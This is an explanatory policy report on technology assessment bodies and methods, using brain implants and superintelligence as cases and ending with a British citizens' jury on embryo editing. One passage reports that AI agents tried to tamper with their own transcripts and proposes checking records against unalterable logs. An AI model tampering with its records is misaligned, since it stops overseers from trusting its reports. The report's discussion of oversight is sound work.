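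These organisations are closely connected. Staff from Rathenau and Karlsruhe wrote the 2009 study with two academics from Amsterdam and Calgary. Most of the parliamentary bodies also belong to the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) network, whose page *Denmark* lists members' new projects, including a German study of AI agents and a Japanese one on neurotechnology. Anyone planning a public deliberation on both technologies could start with such work, but should add witnesses from outside the network.

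The HFEA grew out of a committee that the British government set up in 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, to consider what the law should allow. The committee, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, reported in 1984. It recommended a licensing authority and a ban on keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for research beyond fourteen days, and it printed the formal dissents of members who disagreed. Parliament put both recommendations into law in 1990. The committee was not a mini-public, because ministers picked its members, but it did what an assembly can do. It settled values and then dissolved, and the HFEA has applied the resulting rules ever since. By law the HFEA's chair cannot be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and people from those professions cannot form a majority of its members.

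Part of the arrangement would also work for AI. A temporary group could propose limits, a legislature could adopt them, and a regulator could then enforce them without reopening the moral argument each time. But it will be hard to set a limit that is as easy to check as the fourteen-day one, because any inspector can count days and nobody has an equally simple measure of how close an AI system is to escaping control. A regulator that has to interpret a vague limit ends up making the moral choice itself.

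### How Congress closed its own adviser

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) because legislators got most of their technical information from the executive branch, whose agencies were also asking them for money. One congressman complained in 1972 that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history updated in 2020, the office began with $2 million a year, had $21.3 million by 1995, and produced about 750 assessments and other papers. Twelve legislators sat on its board, six from each party and six from each chamber. OTA's reports set out options without recommending one.

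The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) nearly failed early, as Erica Goldman recounts in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). By 1977 the founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the agency. Board members also had their own aides working inside it. The remedy was for the board to stop involving itself in hiring and in choosing the advisory panels. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and OTA refused. Four years later the Associated Press described the office in a headline as a "nonpartisan player".

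A Congress intent on shrinking government ended its funding in 1995. Critics had several complaints, which the Congressional Research Service collects:

- OTA duplicated work that other agencies did or could do.
- Its studies could take eighteen months or more, and some arrived after the vote they were meant to inform.
- It favoured the Democrats. The missile defence paper was the usual exhibit.
- It consulted organised interest groups but had no good way to gather the informed views of ordinary people. A former member of staff called the charge that it lacked citizen participation "outrageous".

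Another explanation, from Goldman, is that too few members of Congress ever used the office. In her terms, OTA had earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience, meaning its work did not matter enough to the people it was for.

OTA's budget partly supports Goldman's explanation. The row over missile defence took place in the 1980s, yet Congress kept increasing OTA's funding into the 1990s, so the accusation of bias cannot have closed the office on its own. Ron Packard led the case for closure in the House, but he praised OTA's "invaluable service" in the same speech. However, demand for OTA's studies depended on party. Apart from the board and the director, only committee chairs could request a study, and the minority had to go through them. Democrats had dominated Congress for most of OTA's life, so many of the Republicans who took over in 1995 had had little chance to commission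 anything. Goldman's employer also has a reason to favour her explanation, because it is campaigning for a new office and low use is easier to correct than distrust from half of Congress.

A plan to keep a smaller version, with $15 million and 50 fewer staff, inside the Congressional Research Service failed. The Senate's appropriations committee thought the merger would damage the research service. Congress relied on the National Academies for a while, then gradually gave the work to its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 2002, Congress paid for a pilot study on biometrics at the border. GAO published only 16 technology assessments between then and 2019, when it opened a science and technology office with 49 analysts and planned to have 140.

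That replacement is exposed to disputes unrelated to technology. GAO has investigated the White House for withholding federal money, and the White House has targeted GAO. In May 2026 a House committee voted 34–28 to cut GAO's funding by $200 million, to $611.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). A draft law from July, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), would make the science office a permanent part of GAO, but its fact sheet still invited legislators to sponsor it.

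OTA remains closed, although the 1972 statute is still in force and Congress could revive the office by funding it. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, reports that four Democrats and a Republican instead introduced a bill in late October 2026 to create a new Congressional Office of Technology. It would have to answer members' questions within two weeks, which addresses the complaint about slowness. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, the office would also write longer assessments.

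The bill has two weaknesses. First, it provides no money, and supporters most recently requested only $6 million, less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget after adjusting for inflation. Second, the staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from industry for up to a year. An AI engineer who expects to return to a company within a year is badly placed to assess that company's plans, however honest the engineer is. Similar bills have failed in earlier Congresses, and this one had about two months left to pass.

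### How Denmark gave up its board

Denmark's board had almost the opposite structure. The 1995 act, which the government reprinted in its bill to repeal it (Folketinget, *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet*, 2012), barred members of parliament from sitting on the board. A minister appointed the chair and ten other members but had a free choice of only four, because unions, employers, local government, adult education bodies and others nominated the rest. The board set its own tasks and, under the act, was to favour methods that directly involved individual members of the public in the assessment. It became known abroad for the consensus conference, in which lay people question experts and write a report.

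On 15 November 2011 every party in the Danish parliament agreed to raise a reserve fund for research by 300 million kroner. To help pay for it, they dropped the board's annual grant, which was 10.5 million kroner that year, or roughly a thirtieth of the increase.

Nobody involved claimed that the board had done badly. The responsible minister, Morten Østergaard, told a parliamentary committee in *Svar på L 79* (Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser, 2012) that the decision was a matter of priorities and not a criticism of the board's work. The protests came from abroad, from people who could not vote in Denmark. Within three days of the deal, the heads of the European assessment bodies sent an open letter crediting the board with a leading role in the field (EPTA, 2011), and Burchardt wrote in protest from Berlin in December.

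The Danish case is evidence against the idea that closer ties to the public would have protected OTA, which critics said neglected lay citizens. The Danish board had run public events for years, yet no party in parliament voted to protect it. Its participants were few and usually took part only once, on one subject, so they formed no lasting body of supporters. Both bodies closed, although OTA had legislators on its board and the Danish board excluded them. Each relied on an annual grant that politicians could remove without arguing that its work was poor.

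The board proposed its own successor, a private foundation with a public purpose. Ministers agreed to help with starting capital but refused it a regular grant. In *Svar på L 79*, an earlier reply to the same committee, Østergaard (2012) explained that a fixed subsidy would defeat the purpose of the cut, and that parliament could buy the foundation's help like any other service. The second reply added that the foundation would have to compete for work on equal terms.

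That foundation still exists. According to EPTA, it merged with DeltagerDanmark in 2023 and took the name Democracy X in 2024. It was once a full member of the EPTA network and has been an associate member since 2017. It still specialises in public participation and often works with Danish parliamentarians. The business directory companydata.dk lists 55 employees in 2026, revenue of 33.7 million kroner and a small loss. On paper, its income is larger than the state ever gave it, although the old board earned outside money too.

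Denmark no longer has a public body whose job is to raise subjects before a client asks for them. A ministry or a foundation can hire Democracy X to hold an assembly on brain implants, but someone has to want the assembly first, and the parties most likely to pay for it often have an interest in the result. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* describes the Danish foundation's plan to address this conflict of interest with clear rules that keep projects independent of those who pay for them. Such rules protect a project once it exists, but they don't help to raise subjects that no client brings.

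### The 2009 plan for a European body on human enhancement

In their 2009 study for STOA, Coenen and colleagues made the most detailed proposal for an organisation devoted to human enhancement. They tested it on experts in The Hague in October 2008 and on members of the European Parliament and others in Brussels in February 2009.

The experts had found two gaps. The EU had no platform for monitoring or discussing enhancement, where politicians could deliberate on the values at stake and bridge the distance between experts and the wider public. It also lacked an agreed set of principles, which the study calls a normative framework. Existing law did not fill either gap. European rules on medical devices, for instance, would have covered a brain-computer interface, but only to check its medical risks and whether it worked. No one was responsible for judging whether it was fair for some employees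 to have one. The experts thought that professional self-regulation by doctors could help but would not stop practitioners from meeting any request they could profit from.

Coenen and colleagues saw two ways to set up a body. The European Parliament could appoint a temporary committee, as it had for human genetics in 2000. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could instead form a working group that included members of the Parliament, like the one on genetic testing in 2004. They wanted the Parliament involved in either case, because that would give the body a more public role. They also wanted the body to have members from different countries and to consult the public, both while it wrote the framework and during any regulation that followed.

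Writing the framework was the main task. It was meant to help the EU to:

- judge how well enhancement technologies work and how risky they are
- organise a full assessment of their impact, from health and security to law and culture
- decide whether to fund technologies that might disrupt society or conflict with European values
- identify what further research is necessary
- define the limits within which each country may make its own rules
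- prevent harmful side effects in member states and across the EU
- prevent inequalities in healthcare between countries
- prepare a policy on funding enhancement research
- prepare and encourage a wider public dialogue

The body would also commission opinion surveys, watch private research inside and outside Europe, and study risks to individual users, such as addiction.

The study rejected two options for the framework: a total ban, which would require someone to define "human nature", and doing nothing, which would drive patients to the most permissive countries. That left cautious support, cautious restriction or case-by-case judgement. Participants in the Brussels workshop seemed to prefer case-by-case judgement. The philosopher Roberto Mordacci proposed to them that an enhancement could be acceptable if it did not deliberately disfigure the body, narrow what a person is able to desire,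 impair reasoning, obstruct free choice or violate equal dignity. For example, a treatment that produced an athlete whose only desire was to run would fail this test.

Coenen and colleagues warned that the body's work must not be "overloaded by highly visionary or ideological thoughts" that the word "enhancement" attracts. It should monitor groups that promote radical visions, but focus on emerging technologies and observable social trends. If a committee devotes its meetings to uploading minds to computers, it has no time left to discuss students taking Ritalin, and people who came to talk about that stop attending.

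The plan was flawed because it relied on a temporary committee of the Parliament. Such committees disband after a year or two, but judging enhancements case by case requires a permanent mechanism, according to the study itself. The same committee would also have assessed enhancements ranging from cosmetic surgery to gene doping, convened discussions about them and prepared for their regulation.

The EU appears to have created neither version, but parts of the plan came about separately. EU rules adopted in 2017 extended medical device law to some products with no medical purpose, including equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull, although the rules still address safety and not fairness. SIENNA, an EU research project, later drew up ethical guidance on human enhancement and also covered AI. In 2020 the Parliament appointed a temporary committee of the kind Coenen and colleagues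 had in mind, but its subject was AI, and it finished in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

### What an equivalent for superintelligence would need

Much of the 2009 design would carry over, including the mix of expertise and the seats for elected members, but four things would have to change.

Like a citizens' review panel, the organisation would need a legal right to see the companies' documents, and also to examine their unreleased systems. If it relied on their goodwill, it would learn less about a company the more it criticised that company.

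The organisation would have to be permanent, or at least certain to outlast the systems it is studying. The Parliament's AI committee shows how quickly a finished report can become out of date.

The organisation would need a different rule for which visions of the future it discusses. Following the 2009 warning to concentrate on what exists would stop it from discussing superintelligence until it might be too late to act. A better rule would allow any scenario for which someone can state in advance what evidence would make it more or less likely. This would include "AI will do most AI research within three years", since outsiders could check the share each year, but not "AI will awaken the universe".

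Finally, it would need partners in other countries, which a European body for enhancement could more easily have done without.

No existing organisation meets all of these conditions. The government institutes that test AI systems come closest on technical skill. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, inside the department that also promotes the country's AI industry. The institute has no statutory power to demand access to models, so it has depended on agreements with the companies. In 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the same year. The new names need not mean worse testing, but a minister could redirect either body without a vote in the legislature, and neither is responsible for finding out what the public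 would accept. Both could still give an assembly useful evidence.

The UN's scientific panel on AI has the breadth that the institutes lack. The General Assembly set it up in 2025 with 40 members who serve as individuals, no more than two from any one country. It summarises research once a year without telling governments what to do, and a separate Global Dialogue gives governments a place to discuss the results. The panel cannot inspect anything, and its remit excludes military uses of AI, which is a large omission for this subject because armies might be among the first buyers of a superintelligence.

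Enhancement has no equivalent of the testing institutes, but some organisations work on the principles that should guide it. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. Experts drafted it, people outside the organisation commented, and governments negotiated the final text. The recommendation is not binding, but it covers much of what the 2009 framework was supposed to cover for the brain, including uses outside medicine. The Global Observatory for Genome Editing is smaller and less official. The scholars Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha started it to bring more people and more kinds of question into a debate that scientists had largely run themselves. Governments don't have to respond to it, but because it does little beyond convening discussions, it is free to ask whether anyone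 should edit embryos at all, whereas a regulator would start with how to do it safely.

For a country starting now, dividing the work among several organisations would be more realistic than founding one new body. A testing institute with legal powers could assess AI systems, and a medicines regulator could assess implants. An institute modelled on the Rathenau Institute could convene citizens on both technologies and choose the witnesses with an outside panel. Parliament could promise to reply in writing. The convening institute should receive funding for several years at a time, because yearly budget decisions determined the outcome in both the American and Danish cases.

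### A checklist for judging independence

Organisers, journalists and people invited to an assembly can answer most of these questions from public documents, and an organisation's refusal to answer one is also informative.

| Question | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who can end the funding, and how quickly? | Several years' money, or several funders | One line in a yearly budget |
| Who chooses the subject? | A board with mixed membership, open to public requests | Only the majority party, or only paying clients |
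| Who appoints and dismisses the director? | Rival parties or several nominating groups share the decision | One minister, at will |
| Who can change or withhold a report? | Nobody outside the project | The funder approves the final text |
| Has it ever published something its funder disliked? | It can name a case, as OTA could after 1984 | It cannot think of one |
| Does it also license or promote the technology? | No, or another body has the final decision | It would be reviewing its own approvals |
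| How does it get information from companies? | A legal right to documents and systems | Favours that a company can withdraw |
| Where do staff and witnesses come from, and where do they go next? | Published interests and a waiting period | Staff on short leave from the companies under study |
| What happens to minority views? | They appear in the report, as in Warnock's | The report mentions only agreement |
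| Who has to reply to the results? | A named committee or minister, by a set date | "Relevant stakeholders" |

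## Choosing a method of technology assessment

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, made to inform decisions about it. Even an independent, well-funded organisation has to choose a method. It can hire specialists to write a report, let lay citizens question specialists in public, or send social scientists to work beside the engineers while the design is still changing. These methods suit different questions, so a government that picks the wrong one may not learn what it needs to know.

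An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A company has built a brain implant that helps people with early dementia form new memories, and it worked fairly well in a trial of forty patients. The company now wants to sell a version to healthy adults, starting with law students.

### Expert assessment

In an expert assessment, specialists make the judgements. A client sets the question, and a small team reviews the research, interviews the people concerned and estimates the effects. The team then sets out policy options and sends a draft to outside reviewers. Patients and trade unions may submit statements, but they do not help to draw the conclusions.

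For the implant, a neurosurgeon, an economist and a lawyer might write the report. They would give the infection rate, how long the electrodes last and how much patients' memory improves. They would explain that nobody yet knows whether healthy people would benefit, and compare options such as reserving the device for patients or selling it more widely with a compulsory register of side effects. The method is suitable when people disagree mainly about facts and there is enough evidence to settle some of them.

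Experts can miss effects that are hard to measure. In *Making the invisible visible*, Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden (2019) warn that expert assessments tend to leave out moral questions when nobody considers how a technology affects everyday relations between people. Developers often dismiss such worries as being about "soft" impacts. For example, if memory enhancement let one partner in a marriage recall every quarrel word for word, the effect on the marriage would be hard to measure.

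### The Danish consensus conference, step by step

Participatory assessment gives lay citizens or affected groups a share in the judgement. The best-known form is the consensus conference, which the Danish Board of Technology developed. Descriptions differ on details such as the size of the panel, but the usual procedure is this:

1. The organiser appoints a planning committee. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, describes six to eight professional experts. According to *Consensus Conferences*, an encyclopedia article, the committee also includes stakeholders and covers the full range of opinion about the technology.
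2. The organiser recruits 12 to 16 lay people with varied backgrounds and covers their costs. The committee monitors the selection.
3. A writer, often a science journalist, prepares a briefing, and the committee checks that it is fair and readable.
4. The panel spends a first weekend getting to know one another, reading the briefing and raising whatever concerns them.
5. On a second weekend, about a month later, the panel turns its concerns into questions for experts. The members choose the experts they want from a list that the committee has drawn up.
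6. The conference itself takes place in public after another month or so. The experts answer the prepared questions, and then anyone on the panel may ask more.
7. The panel withdraws with a facilitator to write a joint report, often working into the early hours. The members look for conclusions that all of them can accept. According to *The Danish Consensus Conference*, they are not supposed to get there by majority vote or by bargaining.
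8. The experts correct any remaining technical errors but do not comment on the recommendations. The panel then presents the report to parliament and the press.

In a consensus conference, the citizens define the key points of the debate, according to *Consensus Conference*, a guide from the British participation charity Involve. This distinguishes the method from a focus group, in which the sponsor decides what to ask.

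A panel on the memory implant might ask whether a court could order a wearer to hand over a stored memory, or whether wearers could still choose to forget. It might then accept the device for people with dementia, refuse it for anyone under eighteen and forbid employers to ask who has one. It would probably write little about electrodes. This method suits a dispute over values when a decision is pending and the organiser has several months.

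Blok studied a Danish conference, held in May 2003, that examined environmental economics itself, including how it weighs the costs and benefits of environmental policy. Economists had to defend their methods before the lay panel while other experts challenged them. They failed to convince the citizens, largely, Blok argues, because they did not reflect on the values in their own work. He had no access to the panel's private discussions and relied on documents, his own attendance and an interview with the project's coordinator, so his explanation is partly inference. The case still shows why organisers should invite experts who disagree. If one witness says that an implant improves memory by 30%, another can point out that the test consisted of word lists, which the panel might not otherwise have learned.

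Most conferences give citizens less say than that. Lucivero and colleagues argue that organisers often invite citizens as authorities on values and leave the facts to the experts. Citizens then rarely get to challenge which facts are chosen and how they are presented.

### Constructive assessment

Constructive assessment comes from the Netherlands and aims to change the technology during design. The assessors interview developers, suppliers, likely users, insurers and regulators. They then write short scenarios of how the product might spread or go wrong, and bring the same people together in a workshop to argue about them. The developers reconsider their designs in light of the objections, and the assessors may repeat the exercise at the next stage.

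The main result is a different implant, which might have an off switch that only the wearer controls, store its data in the device rather than on the company's server, and use a standard connector so that another firm could replace the battery if the maker went bankrupt. An expert report could recommend all of this, but it might reach the company after the factory had been equipped to make the original design.

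Constructive technology assessment only works if the developers cooperate, and their concerns can dominate it. Lucivero and colleagues report that some constructive workshops mostly discussed start-up firms and regulation. In exercises with lay people, participants did discuss what makes a good life, but their conclusions rarely turned into plans for action. The two methods could therefore complement each other if a lay panel met first and sent two members to the design workshop with a list of demands. Neither the workshop nor the list would be a good way to decide whether the product should exist, because most of the workshop's participants would already be working on it.

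### Real-time assessment and anticipatory governance

Real-time assessment runs alongside research for years. David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz set out the method in a 2002 article, and the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University later put it into practice with money from the US National Science Foundation. CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for the Period October 1, 2008 to September 30, 2009* describes four strands of work:

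- analysing publications and patents to see who is researching what
- surveying the public and scientists, and studying media coverage
- writing scenarios and holding public deliberations about them
- observing and working with scientists in their laboratories, to find out whether the contact changes what they do

The purpose is anticipatory governance, the ability to steer a technology early through foresight, public engagement and cooperation between social and natural scientists. This requires someone to monitor the technology as it develops, but not to predict its future correctly.

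The centre applied all four strands to nanotechnology and the brain, so its study is the closest real precedent for the implant case. The publications showed that nanotechnology was already contributing to research on repairing the brain and connecting it to machines. In survey data, Americans distinguished between therapy and enhancement. Most expected only the wealthiest to get enhancements and thought the government, not the market, should set the terms of access. CNS-ASU reported that working with social scientists had "at least modest" effects on laboratory researchers' knowledge and practice without delaying their projects. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the centre was reporting on its own success to its funder.

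Real-time assessment of the memory implant would produce a series of findings. In the second year, the assessors might notice that consumer electronics firms had begun to file the kind of patents that hospitals used to file. In the third, after talking to a social scientist, the laboratory might add a test of whether volunteers can still forget painful events. The method suits a technology that will take a decade to develop, but it does not require anyone to make a decision at any particular point. Someone should therefore fix dates on which a regulator or assembly will consider the findings.

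### Responsible innovation

Responsible innovation is a set of duties for researchers and their funders. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British funder, sums them up as anticipate, reflect, engage and act. Researchers consider what their work could lead to, question their own motives and assumptions, talk to people outside the laboratory, and change their plans in response. They can use any of the other methods while doing this.

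For the implant, this means attaching conditions to a grant. The funder of a trial with healthy volunteers could require the team to set money aside for removing the devices, to plan for volunteers who come to depend on them, and to pause after the first ten operations for an outside review. It can withhold the next payment if the team does not comply. If the funder has no such power to stop the work, researchers may meet the requirement to "reflect" by pasting the same paragraph into every application.

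### What changes when the object is superintelligence

An assessor can take an implant apart and look up what happened to patients who received it. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so the assessor has to study progress towards it instead, including what present systems can do, how fast that is changing, what the companies plan next and which safeguards would have to work. An expert report that takes eighteen months would be badly out of date on publication. It would be better to issue a short assessment every few months, stating what evidence would change the conclusions.

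Developers hold much of that evidence. Nobody outside Anthropic, for example, could have worked out how much of its research AI now does. Counting publications and patents, the first strand of real-time assessment, fails when companies keep their most important results secret. An assessor without a legal right of access needs at least an agreement that allows it to publish findings the company dislikes.

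The system under study may also interfere with the evidence. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts during the Hugging Face incident, which no implant could do. Assessors should therefore compare a system's records with logs it cannot alter.

Constructive assessment looks attractive because it takes place inside companies while the design is still open. It could settle limited matters, such as when an AI agent must ask a person for permission. But the company can end the cooperation at any time, and a workshop cannot include everyone whom superintelligence would affect. Responsible innovation usually relies on conditions that research councils attach to their funding, but private investors provide most of the money for developing superintelligence. A government could instead attach similar conditions to an operating licence or to a data centre's electricity supply.

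A consensus conference needs the fewest changes. The panel would judge conditions instead of a product, and might decide, for example, who has to check what before a company lets AI run research without supervision. The briefing should include a scenario in which progress stalls, or the panel will take the companies' forecast as its starting point.

### Studying who promotes a vision, and what it does now

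Superintelligence and human enhancement both attract grand promises about the future, which assessors cannot yet check against facts. Vision assessment instead examines the promises themselves, as things that exist today. *Hermeneutic technology assessment* (Mehnert and Grunwald, 2024) describes a related approach that studies "present futures", the images of the future that people hold now.

Lösch, Böhle and colleagues (2019), in *Technology Assessment of Socio-Technical Futures*, divide the assessment of a vision of the future into two parts. The assessor asks what the vision reveals about the society that produced it, including its fears, its interests and who has power in it. The assessor also tracks how people use the vision and whether it attracts funding, shapes regulation or makes one option look inevitable. Looking for the options a vision leaves out is often the most useful step.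 Lösch and colleagues mention the nursing robot, which can distract from reorganising nursing homes.

Suppose the implant company's slogan is "Never forget again". An assessor would find out who coined it and whether investors or health ministers repeat it, and would look for cheaper ways of living with a poor memory that have disappeared from the discussion. For superintelligence, an assessor could start by comparing what a company tells investors, regulators and job applicants to expect over the same five years. If the company tells investors that its system will replace most office work but tells regulators that it will assist office workers, an assembly should see both statements. Assessors should still check whether a vision is technically feasible, because a promise that serves someone's interests can still come true.

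### Coenen and Nordmann on far-fetched futures

Christopher Coenen, who led the 2009 enhancement study for the European Parliament, thinks it is a mistake to ignore the wilder visions, as some assessors would prefer to do. In *Transhumanism in Emerging Technoscience as a Challenge for the Humanities* (Coenen, 2014), he argues that assessors need to engage with transhumanism because it already influences research policy. His main example is an American initiative from the early 2000s to merge nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency were among the institutions that launched or supported it. Participants at its first workshop seriously discussed uploading human minds to computers.

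Coenen is critical of the movement, which he calls an "ersatzreligion". He worked on a nanotechnology study for the German parliament's assessment office, TAB, when the engineer Eric Drexler was predicting tiny machines that could make almost anything from common materials. TAB discussed such visions separately from the chapters on existing science and likely applications, in a chapter of their own. It also warned readers who doubted Drexler not to overlook equally bold promises from respectable institutions. Coenen thinks participants in these debates guard against unscientific beliefs among critics of technology but not among enthusiasts.

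The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticises arguments about speculative technologies that begin with "if" and quietly drop it. For example, "If science could extend life indefinitely, we would have to consider whether withholding it was like murder" becomes "anyone who doubts this research is an accomplice to murder". In Nordmann's phrase, "an imagined future overwhelms the present". He thinks people waste scarce ethical attention on improbable machines when deep brain stimulation is already altering patients' moods. He also doubts that questions about such futures make sense, since people cannot imagine themselves as beings with quite different needs and limits.

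Nordmann accepts that philosophers may use an invented device to explore what people value, as long as they do not present it as a forecast. He also wants the public to ask why it should accept a promised future now, and Coenen's approach is similar. Coenen credits Nordmann's work with helping the German project, and both co-authored the 2019 paper by Lösch and colleagues. Both would let an assembly study who is selling memory implants to healthy people and why. Nordmann would object if the assembly spent a weekend on the legal rights of people with perfect memories before anyone had shown that such people were likely to exist.

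### How Nordmann's objection has aged

Nordmann attacked several forecasts that we can now check, at least in part.

| Forecast he criticised | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Memory enhancements and brain implants will be routine within 30 years (a newspaper article from 2006). | Ten years remain. The first commercial patient for an invasive brain-computer interface had the operation this July, to restore a lost function. |
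| A brain-computer interface might match the speed of natural speech by 2020 (a workshop's draft minutes). | It missed the date. In 2023 two Californian teams reported 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. |
| Molecular manufacturing could arrive in 20 to 50 years and bring global abundance. | Twenty years have nearly passed without it. |
| A picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption" (Nick Bostrom, 2006). | AI writes most of the code at a leading AI company and carries out part of its research. |

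Nordmann was largely right about nanotechnology and partly right about brain-computer interfaces. He had argued that no existing trend led from controlling a device to transmitting thoughts, and the 2023 implants read the brain's signals for moving the lips and tongue, so the user still has to try to speak.

Nordmann was wrong about AI. He objected that Bostrom was asking people to consider the consequences of "something that remains incredible". Superintelligence still does not exist, but Bostrom had claimed only that planners should take the possibility seriously, and governments that had done so in 2007 would be better prepared now. Nordmann's argument about scarce attention is also weaker when the possible harm is very large, because even an unlikely catastrophe can be worth some preparation.

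The problem with that reply is that it would justify a committee on every frightening idea. Nordmann's paper contains a better test. He says that one can recognise reasonable extrapolations by checking whether they underwrite research that someone is currently funding. Superintelligence now passes easily, because leading companies have made it their goal and pay for the work. It would have passed by soon after 2010, when DeepMind's founders set up the company in London to build general AI. Memory implants for patients also pass. A society of people who never forget does not pass yet, so an assembly can leave it for later.

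### The values hidden in an assessment

Technology assessors like to present themselves as neutral. Armin Grunwald argued in 1999 that their field suffers from "normative deficits" because it does not deal openly with its own value judgements. Lucivero and colleagues find two versions of this problem, both involving values that the assessors do not examine.

They use the term "meta-normativity" for the underlying ideal that a more inclusive process will lead to better decisions and a better society. Organisers who hold this ideal may never check whether it is true. They also make choices that affect the result, such as whom to invite and how to keep order, and nobody can challenge these choices unless the organisers explain them.

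"In-normativity" refers to the values that participants and assessors bring into the process. These values affect who counts as an expert and which worries get onto the agenda. Organisers who call a session "How can we make superintelligence safe?" have already assumed that someone will build it. If a briefing lists infection under "risks" and personality change under "other issues", its writers have ranked the two before the panel arrives.

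The authors propose three remedies:

- Assessors should show how participants actually negotiate the terms on which they take part, and not assume that deliberation improves decisions or democracy by itself.
- Everyone involved should discuss the rules of the process and the biases in how people talk about the technology.
- Assessors should admit that they hold ideals about both good outcomes and good procedure, and examine those ideals critically.

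The advice is sound but general, and it comes without evidence from a trial. It also leaves open whether an assessor should recommend a position or only set out the alternatives. Citizens who have given up three weekends may not want to spend one of them on procedure. Organisers could start more quickly by publishing a single page before the first session that states what they hope for, who wrote the question and what they left out. The panel can then take an hour to change the question. In *Technology Futures*, acatech, the German academy of engineering, similarly asks scenario writers to disclose their values, agendas and interests.

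Disclosure will not make an assessor neutral because, as Lösch and colleagues point out, assessors influence the debates they study simply by giving advice. A government that commissions a study of superintelligence already signals to its ministries that they should take the idea seriously.

### Matching the method to the task

Most projects will need more than one method. For the implant, an expert report could supply the facts for a consensus conference, and the conference's demands could then go to a design workshop. For superintelligence, frequent expert assessments and a study of the companies' visions should come before any lay panel meets. The times below are approximate.

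| Method | Question it suits | Time available | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert assessment | What are the likely effects, and what could the law do about them? | Six months to two years; for AI, short updates every few months | Published research and interviews; for AI, company records and unreleased systems |
| Consensus conference | What should we allow, and on what conditions? | Several months, including three weekends | Experts who disagree, and a decision-maker willing to receive the report |
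| Constructive assessment | How should the design change? | The design period, with a workshop at each stage | Developers who will share their plans and alter them |
| Real-time assessment | What is changing, and who should know about it? | Several years | Laboratories, survey data, patents and publications |
| Responsible innovation | What must researchers do before the next step? | The life of the grant or licence | Power to withhold money or permission |
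| Vision assessment | Who is promoting this future, and what is it doing now? | Weeks to months | Mostly public statements, plus funding records |

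## Setting the question and choosing the participants

After picking a method, an organiser still has to decide what to ask and whom to invite, and either choice can determine much of the result before anyone meets. The organisers of two recent events made almost opposite choices. In September 2022, patients and their relatives considered a narrow question about embryo editing in a British citizens' jury, a small panel that hears witnesses and answers a set question. In November 2025, a citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland brought together 40 residents, chosen by lottery, to discuss the whole subject of AI.

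### A narrow question for patients

The jury's 21 members spent four days at a genomics campus near Cambridge as guests of Wellcome Connecting Science, which runs public engagement there. The organisation's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022) gives their question as "Are there any circumstances under which a UK Government should consider changing the law ..." British law forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

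The words "for serious genetic conditions" excluded enhancement. The organisers pictured editing as a service of the National Health Service (NHS) for families with a serious inherited disease, and no speaker on the programme argued for giving a healthy child a better memory. The jurors still recommended that nobody use the technology for enhancement or cosmetic reasons. A government could note this recommendation but should not treat it as a considered opinion, because the jurors never heard the case for enhancement.

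The organisers also told the jurors to assume that editing would one day make only the intended changes. This kept the discussion on ethics rather than error rates, but it also meant that the jurors never said how much risk to a child they would accept. Four years later, the 2026 base-editing preprint still called clinical use premature, so the jury's answer applies to a technology that does not yet exist.

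The most painful arguments were about the word "serious". Some jurors with a genetic condition took it as a judgement on their own lives, while others learned that their condition might not be severe enough to count. "Does that seriousness reduce the value of my life?" one asked. Parents who had lost a child tended to see it differently. Some jurors wanted to replace "serious" with "suffering", but admitted that this was just as hard to define. Organisers can deliberately leave such a word undefined if they plan time to discuss it. These jurors had to ask for a session on it, which they got on the last morning.

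### 17 to 4, 19 to 2 or 21 to 0

The published result is 17 to 4 in favour of considering a change in the law. The vote was less simple than that. On the second day the jurors had answered yes, no or don't know, and the result was 16, 2 and 3. Several then complained that the word "any" made the question leading and hard to answer with a no. The organisers switched to a scale from 0 to 10, with a statement beside some of the numbers, and used it for the final vote:

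| Position on the scale | Statement beside it, in short | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The government should be debating a change in the law now | 7 |
| 9 | (none) | 6 |
| 8 | It should consider a change, but only with strong guarantees | 4 |
| 6 | Uncertain, leaning towards yes, with conditions | 2 |
| 2 | There may be acceptable circumstances in the future, but not now | 2 |
| 0 | In no circumstances, now or ever | 0 |

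The 17 to 4 result counts two people who leaned towards yes as opponents. Counting them as supporters makes it 19 to 2. The other two jurors, at position 2, also accepted that the right circumstances might arise some day, so the literal answer to the question was 21 to 0. The vote measured little because everyone could say yes to the question. The jurors disagreed over timing and conditions, and the 15 recommendations show more of that disagreement than the vote does.

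| Theme | What should be in place before any change in the law | Support, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| How to decide (4 recommendations) | A plan and timetable, diverse voices in every decision, care not to marginalise people further, continuing contact with patients | 19–20 |
| Support and access (6) | A framework for consent, a real choice to refuse, balanced evidence about life with a condition, support services, a public information hub, free and equal treatment | 17–20 |
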